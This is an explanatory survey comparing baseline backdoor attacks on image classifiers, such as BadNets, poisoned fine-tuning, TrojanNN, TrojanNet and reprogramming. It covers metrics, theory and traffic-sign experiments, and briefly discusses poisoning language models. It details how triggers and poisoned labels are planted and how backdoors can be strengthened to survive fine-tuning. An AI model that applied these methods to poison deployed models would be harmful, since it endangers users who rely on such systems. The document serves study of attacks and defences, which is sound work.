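# Baseline backdoor attacks on image classifiers: BadNets, poisoned fine-tuning, reprogramming and trojan networks compared

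## What a backdoor is and how attacks are measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right labels for a large collection of example images. A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in such a network. The network works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the network returns a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target label.

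The usual example is a classifier for US street signs that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built in *BadNets*. It labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign carried a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. On signs without the sticker, its accuracy fell by less than 1%, so an owner who tested it on ordinary photographs would have noticed nothing. A self-driving car that relied on it might have driven through the intersection without stopping. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label.

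Gu and his co-authors planted this behaviour by poisoning the training data, which means adding images that show the trigger and carry the attacker's label. During training the network comes to treat the trigger as a strong feature of the target class. The share of training images that the attacker has tampered with is the poisoning rate. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write it as

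$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of poisoned images}}{\text{number of training images}}$$

In a traffic-sign dataset with 39,209 training images, a poisoning rate of 1% means about 392 poisoned images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common conditions, tests rates between 0.1% and 10%. Some attackers alter only the images and keep the correct labels. This "clean-label" poisoning is harder to spot by looking through the data, but it typically takes more poisoned images to work.

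An attacker must also choose which images the trigger affects. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes three common schemes. In an all-to-one attack, every image with the trigger gets the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the image's true class, and may be, for example, the next class on the list. A one-to-one attack affects only one source class, for example by causing only stop signs to be classified as speed limits. The metrics below assume an all-to-one attack, because it has a single target label against which to count successes.

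### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example, like an image with a backdoor trigger, has something added that makes a classifier fail. Adversarial perturbations, which Gu and colleagues call "bugs in non-malicious models", exploit weaknesses in an honestly trained network, whereas an attacker puts a backdoor there deliberately. For example, other researchers had already designed stickers that made an honestly trained network misread a stop sign, but they had to find a pattern to which that network happened to be vulnerable. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any sticker, including an inconspicuous one, and then train the network to react to it.

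Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, add two further contrasts between adversarial patterns and backdoor triggers, though both have exceptions. Adversarial patterns are usually irregular noise that the attacker computes after training, and they usually fit one particular image, whereas one trigger works on all images. However, some adversarial patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, fool a network on many different images, and TrojanNN computes its trigger from an already trained network. The consistent difference between the two kinds of attack is whether the attacker changed the model.

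A backdoor attacker therefore has to act twice, once before the model goes into use and once when presenting the triggered image. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes backdoor attacks more narrowly, as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. This description fits poisoning well, but it fits less well when the attacker edits a finished model and never touches its training data.

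### What the attacker controls

Training a network is expensive, so many users pay an outside company to do it or download a pretrained network and adapt it. Both practices give attackers an opportunity to insert a backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the user does not fully trust the supplier and accepts the model only if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches some threshold. Because the attacker cannot see those images, the backdoored model must do well on ordinary images in general to be accepted.

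How much an attacker can do depends on the point of entry. The weakest attacker can only add images to a training set, perhaps by posting them where a data collector will find them. A malicious training company controls the data, the settings of the learning algorithm, and the weights it delivers. Someone who alters a finished model file and uploads it again may have no access to the original training data but can change anything in the file. Abbasi and colleagues classify attacks roughly this way, separating those that poison datasets from those that modify models, and add a category for attacks that generate their triggers only when the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues make finer distinctions, based on whether the attacker can control training data, model parameters, test data or source code, whether they can query the model, and whether they can change labels.

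The standard baselines start from different positions:

| Baseline | What the attacker has | What the attacker trains |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | The training images, or the entire training run | The victim model, from scratch |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | A pretrained model and a poisoned dataset | The victim model, for some further time |
| TrojanNN | A finished model, without its original training data | The victim model, after computing a trigger from it |
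| TrojanNet | A finished model whose structure the attacker can extend | A separate small network that recognises triggers |
| Reprogramming | A finished model and a poisoned dataset | Only layers around the frozen model |

The literature does not always classify these attacks the same way. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues allow the attacker to change the learning rate or even set weights by hand, but their method relies mainly on poisoned images, so Wu and colleagues class it as a data-poisoning attack. They class TrojanNN as an attack in which the adversary controls training, although that adversary starts with a model someone else has already trained. The BadNets attacker may not change the network's architecture, because the user specifies it. TrojanNet depends on changing the architecture. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a few neurons and connections but can neither retrain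 the victim model nor see its training data.

Attack scores are hard to compare when the attackers have different access. An attacker who can rewrite a model file ought to achieve more than one who can only poison a few hundred images, so a higher score for the former is not evidence of a cleverer method. In *Backdoor in Seconds*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) compare their new attack with BadNets, fine-tuning, reprogramming and TrojanNet, and write that all four baselines need the original training data. This contradicts the threat model of TrojanNet's inventors, who train their small network on trigger patterns and miscellaneous image patches.

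Some attacks fit none of these positions. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and similar systems, lists TrojViT, which plants a backdoor by flipping individual bits in a computer's memory and needs no poisoned training images. None of the baselines works at the hardware level.

### Datasets and victim models

Studies of backdoor attacks often use three public image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is the natural choice for the stop-sign scenario. ImageNet-1k is much larger and covers a thousand categories of animals, objects and scenes. Its photographs vary in size, but the input to classifiers is commonly 224 × 224 pixels.

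| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Resolution | Average share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 10% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 39,209 | 12,630 | 32 × 32 in BackdoorBench | 2.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation set) | varies, often 224 × 224 | 0.1% |

A result "on ImageNet" may come from a reduced version of the dataset, because many studies use one to save computing time. Wu and colleagues, for example, use Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

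The victim model is the network in which the attacker plants the backdoor. For years it was nearly always a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image, so that each neuron responds to a limited region and neurons in the same channel apply the same filter. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to the block's output, which makes very deep networks trainable. The number in a name like ResNet-50 is the number of layers.

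A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and relates the patches through a mechanism called attention, which lets any part of the image influence any other. The ViT that Guo and colleagues attack has more than 86 million weights.

CLIP is larger again, with over 284 million parameters, and consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained them on captioned pictures so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar embeddings. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with those of the class names and picks the closest. The image network can be either a ResNet or a ViT, and the two versions appear as separate victim models in comparisons. Other systems also use CLIP as a component, and according to *Safety in Embodied AI*, a single compromised encoder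 of this kind passes its backdoor on to all the tasks built on it.

These models differ widely in accuracy even without an attack. In BackdoorBench, a ViT classifies 96.56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and an 18-layer ResNet 93.65%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ViT scores 76.98% and the ResNet 57.81%. In Guo and colleagues' tests, CLIP with a ViT image encoder and no special training on German traffic signs classifies only 32.76% of the traffic sign dataset GTSRB correctly. A backdoored model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's accuracy when it has no backdoor.

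### Measuring an attack

An attacker wants the trigger to work and wants everything else to look normal. Papers measure these two aims separately. Take a test set of $N$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$, a target label $t$, and write $T(x_i)$ for an image after the attacker has added the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the target label:

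$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : f(T(x_i)) = t\}}{N}$$

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary images that receive their correct label:

$$\mathrm{CA} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}{N}$$

The clean accuracy loss compares the backdoored model with an unattacked one of the same kind:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CA} = \mathrm{CA}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{CA}_{\text{backdoored}}$$

Guo and colleagues would report a drop in accuracy from 95% to 93% as a loss of 2 percentage points. Abbasi and colleagues subtract the other way round and would report −2, so it helps to check the sign before comparing figures from two papers.

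Measuring an attack requires both ASR and clean accuracy. A broken classifier that labels every picture "cat" has an ASR of 100% for the target "cat", but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Clean accuracy alone is also not enough, since an untouched classifier loses none and has no backdoor.

The ASR formula can overstate an attack's success because some test images already belong to the target class. For example, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 are cats. Suppose the target label is "cat" and the model is perfect and has no backdoor, so the trigger doesn't change its answers. With the trigger on all 10,000 images, the model still labels the 1,000 cats as cats, so its ASR is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%, even though no attack has taken place. Excluding the cats gives an ASR of 0 / 9,000, or 0%.

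On ImageNet-1k, with 50 validation images per class, this floor is 50 / 50,000, or 0.1%. GTSRB's classes vary in size, so its floor depends on which sign the attacker targets and averages about 2.3%. An ASR of 4% would therefore be indistinguishable from failure on CIFAR-10 but about forty times the floor on ImageNet-1k.

Authors handle the complication in different ways. Popovic and colleagues keep the target-class images, so that the denominator stays the same for every target, and remark that the choice hardly matters when ASR is near 100%. The arithmetic bears them out. If all the stamped cats keep their label, then on CIFAR-10

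$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all images}} = 10\% + 0.9 \times \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without cats}}$$

and an attack that succeeds on 95% of the other images scores 95.5% overall. For weak attacks the distortion is larger: one that moves half of the other images to "cat" gets 55%. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) excludes the target class from its definition. Wu and colleagues must do the same if their bookkeeping is to hold, since they state that ASR and robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that still get their correct label, add up to at most 1. A stamped cat with the label "cat" would otherwise count towards both.

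*Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) uses a stricter count. An image counts as a success only if it is outside the target class and the clean model had not already given it the target label. But the formula, read literally, divides by the size of the whole test set, so even a perfect attack on CIFAR-10 could not score above 90%.

Classifiers make mistakes, and a trigger may cover part of the object. The most informative floor for the attack success rate is therefore the percentage of the same triggered images that an unattacked copy of the model assigns to the target class. This should be close to 10% for an accurate model on CIFAR-10, but it could differ noticeably from the class's true share for CLIP on GTSRB, which misclassifies two images in three.

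*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) introduced a related control, in which the experimenters add a wrong pattern to images in place of the trigger. Ideally, the model assigns none of these images to the target class, because if any pattern activated the backdoor, the model's owner could discover it by accident.

### Why a new attack needs baselines

Popovic and colleagues note that most attacks aim for an ASR above 95%, so a high score is normal for a published method. To test whether a new idea contributed anything, researchers have to run an established attack on the same dataset and victim model. Wu and colleagues choose the methods in their benchmark with this in mind, using classic attacks as baselines and comparing them with the newest ones to gauge the field's progress. They complain that researchers often test new methods against few predecessors,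 on few models and datasets, partly because older methods are hard to reproduce.

Even a well-matched comparison has some noise, because experimenters usually pick the images to poison at random. Wu and colleagues report that ASR can fluctuate considerably when they repeat an attack, and that the choice of images matters most at low poisoning rates. If each attack was run only once, a difference of one or two points in ASR is weak evidence that one is better.

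Guo and colleagues give no BadNets result for a ViT on ImageNet because training the model from scratch exceeded their budget, and they report no baselines for CLIP because they considered its paired images and captions intractable to poison. A baseline may also be a simplified version of the attack it is named after. Their reprogramming baseline, for instance, trains only a single added output layer, although the general method also lets the attacker learn a transformation of the input image.

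## BadNets: training on images stamped with a trigger

BadNets is the oldest of the standard baselines. Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data after ruling out a more obvious design, in which a second network detects the trigger.

### The separate network that the attacker cannot use

In the design they ruled out, two networks receive the same image. One is an ordinary classifier $g$. The other is a detector $d$, which outputs 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. A final merging layer combines their outputs:

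$$f(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } d(x) = 0 \\ t & \text{if } d(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

To make the false label depend on what the image shows, the attacker needs three networks: the ordinary classifier, a copy of it with shuffled output labels, and a detector that selects between the two.

In the 2019 journal version of their paper, Gu and colleagues call this design invalid because the user chooses the architecture and would easily notice extra parts. The original network therefore has to classify images, detect the trigger and combine the two results by itself, and they ran experiments to test whether it can.

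### The procedure and the loss

The attacker picks a fraction $p$ of the $N$ correctly labelled training images at random. The attacker copies each one, adds the trigger to the copy and changes the copy's label. The training set then contains both the originals, with their correct labels, and the altered copies. The trigger is the only visible difference between an original and its copy, so the network has to respond to the trigger to predict both labels.

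Because the copies enlarge the dataset, $p$ is not quite the poisoning rate:

$$\rho = \frac{pN}{N + pN} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

Copying half of the images gives a poisoning rate of 33%, and copying all of them gives 50%.

Training then proceeds much as it would on honest data. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output is from the label in the dataset, and the training algorithm looks for weights $\theta$ that make the total loss small. With poisoned data, the total has two parts:

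$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x \,\in\, D_{\text{copied}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, t\big)$$

The left-hand sum is the ordinary training loss. The right-hand sum is small when the network gives stamped images the target label $t$. Dividing by the number of images turns this into a weighted average:

$$(1-\rho)\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{triggered}}$$

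The poisoning rate sets how much weight the backdoor gets during training. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) write a loss in which every image appears once clean and once stamped, which corresponds to a rate of 50%, but they use a rate of 10% in their experiments.

The attacker does not need to alter the training algorithm. In some tests, however, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or the number of images per update to get the training error to converge, which only an attacker who controls the training run can do.

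### Why one network can learn both tasks

The two sums don't conflict over labels, because a stamped image is a different input from its original. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoor as multitask learning, in which one model learns a main task and a second task that the attacker has added. Multitask models usually have separate outputs for each task, but a backdoored model uses one set of labels for both, and the trigger switches it from the main task to the attacker's.

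Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show mathematically when a model has room for the second task. Their simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each pixel of an image $x$ by a weight, adds up the results to get $\langle w^*, x\rangle$, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. Suppose that ordinary images never use some direction $\eta$ in pixel space, so that $\langle \eta, x\rangle = 0$ for all of them, and that the correct classifier ignores this direction too. The attacker uses $\eta$ as the trigger, and training on poisoned data can arrive at the weights $w = w^* + c\,\eta$. On an ordinary image, nothing changes:

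$$\langle w, x\rangle = \langle w^*, x\rangle + c\,\langle \eta, x\rangle = \langle w^*, x\rangle$$

On a triggered image, the total rises by a fixed amount:

$$\langle w, x+\eta\rangle = \langle w^*, x\rangle + c\,\lVert\eta\rVert^2$$

If $c$ is large enough, the second term outweighs anything in the picture, and the model assigns every triggered image to the target class. A corner pixel in a scanned digit is one such direction. If the corner is black in every ordinary image, the weight on that pixel doesn't affect accuracy on those images, so training can set it to whatever value fits the poisoned labels.

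Manoj and Blum generalise this spare room into memorization capacity, the number of sets of irrelevant inputs that a family of models can label arbitrarily while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates their result that a successful attack exists if the capacity is above zero, and that an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors with different triggers at once if it is at least $k$. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success.

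The theory also bears on how many images an attacker must poison. In the linear case, the required number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ measures the complexity of the model family, $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered images on which the attack may fail, and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails through an unlucky sample. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned images, but they can make up a tiny share of a large dataset. These theorems assume two classes and a learner that fits its training data as closely as possible, and they give a rate of growth, not a usable number of images for a deep network.

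Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible, but the network still has to learn it, and in practice it often does so early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) followed nine attacks and found that in the first few epochs, or passes through the data, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and faster still at higher poisoning rates. The paper attributes this to the explicit link between trigger and label in the poisoned images, whereas any clean dataset contains some difficult images. Wu and colleagues add that poisoned images all push the weights towards the same class, so their updates reinforce one another, while clean images push them towards many classes.

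Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, adopt an account from earlier research in which the network first learns the backdoor in a few epochs, then gradually learns the clean task over a longer period. BadNets does not always follow this pattern. In some of Wu and colleagues' runs, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, and the attack still ended with a high success rate.

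### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used a standard network for the task, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Without an attack, it classified 99.5% of digits correctly. They tested two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They had checked that this corner was dark in all the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

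The single-target attack aims to make the network label one digit as a particular other digit when the trigger is present. BadNets tested all 90 such digit pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67%, against 0.5% for the honest network. The error on triggered images, meaning the share that did not receive the attacker's label, never exceeded 0.09%. That maximum occurred when triggered 1s were supposed to become 5s, and it corresponds to one of the 1,135 images of the digit 1 in the MNIST test set.

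The single-target attack is one-to-one, while later papers such as *NNoculation* (2020) also test all-to-one attacks. Gu and colleagues report the error on triggered images only for the source digit, so it is unclear from their figures whether a triggered 7 would also have been classified as a 5.

BadNets also tests an all-to-all attack, in which a triggered digit $i$ is classified as $i+1$, with 9 presumably becoming 0. This is harder than an all-to-one attack, where the network can ignore the digit once it detects the trigger, and a fixed bonus for the target class is enough, as in the linear example. Fixed bonuses can't produce the all-to-all attack, because each class from 1 to 9 would need a larger bonus than the class before it, while class 0 would need a larger bonus than class 9. The network has to recognise the digit and give it a different label when the trigger is present.

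The backdoored network gave triggered images the attacker's label almost as reliably as it classified clean ones. Its average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean images. The honestly trained network's error on clean images was slightly higher, at 0.50%, but on MNIST's 10,000 test images that difference is about two digits and is probably noise. It makes sense that the backdoored network's two error rates are similar, since a network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 will also shift a triggered 4 to the wrong label.

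Gu and colleagues trained networks on datasets in which 10%, 33% or 50% of the images were backdoored. As this fraction rose, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose, as expected from the weighted loss. The attack already worked at 10%. They did not test lower fractions, so the experiment doesn't establish the minimum the attack needs. It also can't separate the effect of the fraction from that of the number of poisoned images, because both rose together.

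### Traffic signs

The street-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and Faster R-CNN. Unlike a plain classifier, Faster R-CNN has to find the signs in a street scene before classifying them. One convolutional network extracts features from the photograph, another proposes regions that might contain a sign, and a final network classifies each region. Gu and colleagues grouped the signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings.

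BadNets uses three stickers as triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each is about the size of a Post-it note and goes on the lower part of the sign. The dataset records a box around every sign, which BadNets uses to place the sticker automatically and scale it to the size of the sign. It cannot tilt the sticker to match the sign's angle, because the dataset does not record angles. For each trigger, BadNets trains one network to classify stop signs with that sticker as speed-limit signs.

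| Result (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs correct | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits correct | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs correct | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stickered stop signs classified as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

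The loss of less than one percentage point emphasised in the paper's introduction applies to the yellow square. With the flower, average accuracy rose slightly, and with the bomb it fell by 2.9 points. Accuracy in the target class showed a larger drop than the averages did. All three backdoored networks were worse at recognising ordinary speed limit signs, and the one with the bomb trigger lost 12 points. A user who checked each class separately would have been more likely to notice something odd than one who checked only the overall score.

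A sticker can also confuse an honestly trained network, so some stickered stop signs might have been classified as speed limits even without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues do not report how many, but their honestly trained network still recognised 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square. It can therefore have classified at most 18.7% of them as speed limits, far below the backdoored network's 90.3%.

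BadNets also tested an attack meant to give any sign with a sticker a random wrong label. With the yellow square as the sticker, the backdoored network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the honestly trained network. Average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.4%, a larger drop than in the stop-sign attacks.

All these stickers were digital. To try a physical one, the researchers put an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that the backdoor can work outside the dataset, but not how reliably it works at other distances, angles or times of day.

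### What the researchers found inside

Gu and colleagues also looked for the part of each network that detected the trigger. In the digit networks, they found it in the first layer. When they plotted that layer for the all-to-all networks, a few filters appeared to be used only to detect the backdoor, for both the single-pixel and pattern triggers. Each filter in that layer covers 5 × 5 pixels, and the trigger always had the same size and position, so a single filter could detect it directly.

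BadNets found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. It suggests that the network may build its trigger detector gradually over several layers, because signs and their stickers appear at many scales and angles. The paper also compared each neuron's average activation, or output, in the last convolutional layer on clean and triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger hardly affected the rest. In effect, these groups are the detector from the separate-network design, built from neurons the network already had.

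The comparison shows which neurons respond to the trigger, but not that they cause the wrong label. When the researchers amplified these neurons before a user retrained the network on Swedish signs, accuracy on triggered images fell further, which is stronger evidence that the neurons cause the errors.

Later researchers turned the comparison into a standard measure called trigger-activated change. For a neuron with activation $a_i$, it is the average difference that the trigger makes:

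$$\mathrm{TAC}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[a_i(T(x)) - a_i(x)\big]$$

Iwahana and colleagues point out that defenders usually cannot compute it because they do not know the trigger. Defenders have to estimate from clean images which neurons the trigger would affect.

### Later versions under the same name

In current papers, "BadNets" usually means any attack that stamps a fixed, visible patch on training images and changes their labels. The trigger pattern and target class vary. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) gives a checkerboard as its example of a BadNets trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) uses a coloured square of 2 × 2 pixels and restricts the attacker to poisoning data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) poisons 10% of the images by default and targets class 0 on CIFAR-10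 but class 1 on GTSRB.

Iwahana and colleagues use a typical recent version of BadNets. Their trigger is a picture of a sunflower, their poisoning rate is 10%, and their target for every triggered image is the first class. They train an 18-layer ResNet for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. Only the basic method and the 10% rate match the original experiments. Their version of TrojanNN also stamps a sunflower, with a transparent background, although the original TrojanNN computes its trigger from the victim model.

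The BadNets baseline in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) uses half that poisoning rate, with similar success:

| Dataset | Iwahana and colleagues, 10% poisoned: CA / ASR (%) | *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, 5% poisoned: CA / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | not tested | 99.0 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.81 / 100 | 92.1 / 100 |
| GTSRB | 95.08 / 100 | 90.3 / 98.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.98 / 99.97 | 82.9 / 100 |

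At these rates, a new attack can score only a slightly higher ASR than BadNets, so newer methods aim for other improvements, such as less visible triggers, fewer poisoned images or resistance to defences. Clean accuracy varies much more, with a gap of about 21 points on Tiny ImageNet. The difference in poisoning rate is unlikely to explain a gap of that size, but a different victim network could, since the unattacked models in Wu and colleagues' benchmark differ almost as much on this dataset.

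## Fine-tuning a pretrained model on poisoned images

BadNets usually starts from a network with random weights, but many users fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a new task. An attacker can backdoor a fine-tuned model in two ways. In poisoned fine-tuning, the attacker fine-tunes a clean pretrained model on poisoned images and passes it on to a victim, who uses it as it is. Alternatively, the attacker poisons the pretrained model, and the victim, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tunes it on clean images. The second attack is harder because the backdoor has to survive training that the attacker doesn't control.

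### What changes from BadNets

Poisoned fine-tuning can use the same stamped images, false labels and loss as BadNets, but it starts from a pretrained model. For their fine-tuning baseline, Guo and colleagues applied their BadNets training procedure to a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset related to ImageNet-1k. The attack took 10.9 hours on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 hours on GTSRB, compared with 15.6 and 5.9 hours when training from scratch.

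The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is usually lower in fine-tuning, because large updates would overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) used a rate of 0.001 to backdoor a small pretrained network, 0.0001 for a larger one trained on ImageNet, and 0.000001 for CLIP. They also processed fewer images per update for the two larger models, which is another reason to make smaller updates.

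Fine-tuning often needs fewer epochs too, though not always. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) trains on poisoned images for 10 epochs, whereas Jia and colleagues used 200.

The attacker must also decide which layers to train. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* trains only the final linear layer, so the backdoor relies on features the model could already detect. An attacker who updates every layer can give the model new features that respond to the trigger.

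### Why clean accuracy usually survives

When a pretrained model already classifies clean images well, those images produce only small updates during fine-tuning. Stamped images produce large updates at first because the model still predicts their true labels instead of the attacker's target label. Training on clean images also counteracts any change that would reduce accuracy on them.

Clean accuracy can survive even without a pretrained start. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a simple model with two classes, each a cloud of points with Gaussian noise. The attacker moves a fraction $\pi$ of one class a distance $\alpha$ in the direction of the trigger and gives those points the other class's label. After training, clean accuracy is

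$$\mathrm{CA} = \Phi(S) + O(\pi^2)$$

where $\Phi(S)$ is the accuracy of the best clean classifier and $S$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise. The formula has no term proportional to $\pi$, because to that order the poison shifts the model's scores for the two clean classes by opposite amounts, and the effects on average accuracy cancel. Individual classes can still change, as accuracy on speed limit signs did in the BadNets street-sign experiment.

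Their analysis also suggests that the trigger strength needed for a given success rate depends on which layers the attacker trains. It grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the features are frozen, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger would have to be 10 times stronger if the features are frozen, but only about 3.2 times stronger if the model can learn such a feature.

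Seddik and Seddik tested the attack on points drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to the handwritten digits 3 and 8. With 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered examples with feature learning and 15% without it. They also trained a neural network both ways on several image datasets, including CIFAR-10, and the attack needed a weaker trigger when the network could learn features.

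### Does a larger model need more poison?

Guo and colleagues ran BadNets on models of different sizes and recorded how many poisoned images and how much time the attack needed to reach an ASR above 90%. Both increased with model size. They conclude that traditional backdoor attacks are not feasible for large pretrained models.

This conclusion goes further than their evidence. Training time would rise with model size even if the number of poisoned images stayed the same, because each pass through a larger model takes more computation. Their own fine-tuning baseline also achieved an ASR above 97% on all three datasets with a large ViT. The longest of these attacks, on ImageNet, took 19.5 hours, and many attackers could run an attack that long.

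Later work on language models found no such increase in the number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that disrupts the model's output, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on far more clean text, so the poisoned share of its training data was about 22 times smaller than the smallest model's.

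Seddik and Seddik present their theory as a possible explanation for this result, but it is only a partial one. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows 22-fold, $\pi$ falls by a factor of 22, and under their formula the trigger must still be about 2.2 times stronger. With frozen features, it would have to be 4.7 times stronger.

Neither of these later papers varies the size of an image classifier, so they don't directly test Guo and colleagues' result. Text models trained from scratch may also behave differently from fine-tuned image models. Still, the language-model result is a good reason not to assume that larger models are generally harder to poison.

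### Training small added modules

Many users no longer update all of a large model's weights. The most common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$A$ and $B$ share a small inner dimension $r$, called the rank. For example, a 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but with a rank of 8, LoRA trains only 12,288, or about 2% as many. A user can download these corrections as a small file called an adapter and add them to a model.

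The direct comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning on poisoned data come from language models. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found that LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning but was more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which aims only to reduce accuracy. In their theoretical analysis, LoRA's restricted updates respond less to altered training examples, and this advantage depends on the rank and the size of the initial values in $A$. The analysis assumes infinitely wide networks whose features barely change in training, so it leaves out the feature learning that Seddik and Seddik found helps the attacker.

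*SCOUT* (2025) also found full fine-tuning more vulnerable to backdoors than LoRA, though full fine-tuning was on average 6.3 points more accurate on ordinary text. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor LoRA adapters too.

For image models, the best guide is Seddik and Seddik's comparison of frozen and learned features. Its results are consistent with the language results, but LoRA falls between the two cases because it changes the model's internal features within tight limits.

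### From US to Swedish traffic signs

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when the victim does the fine-tuning. The attacker trains a backdoored network on US traffic signs and publishes it. The victim downloads it, replaces the network's three output classes with five classes of Swedish signs, and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images. The convolutional layers stay frozen, including the neurons that respond to the trigger.

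The US target label no longer exists in the Swedish network, so the researchers measured success by how far the trigger reduced accuracy. They compared the result with that of a Swedish network built the same way from a clean US network. They also tried to strengthen the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons before the victim received the network.

| Network and multiplier | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy with trigger (%) | Gap (points) |
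|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored, × 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| Backdoored, × 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| Backdoored, × 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| Backdoored, × 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
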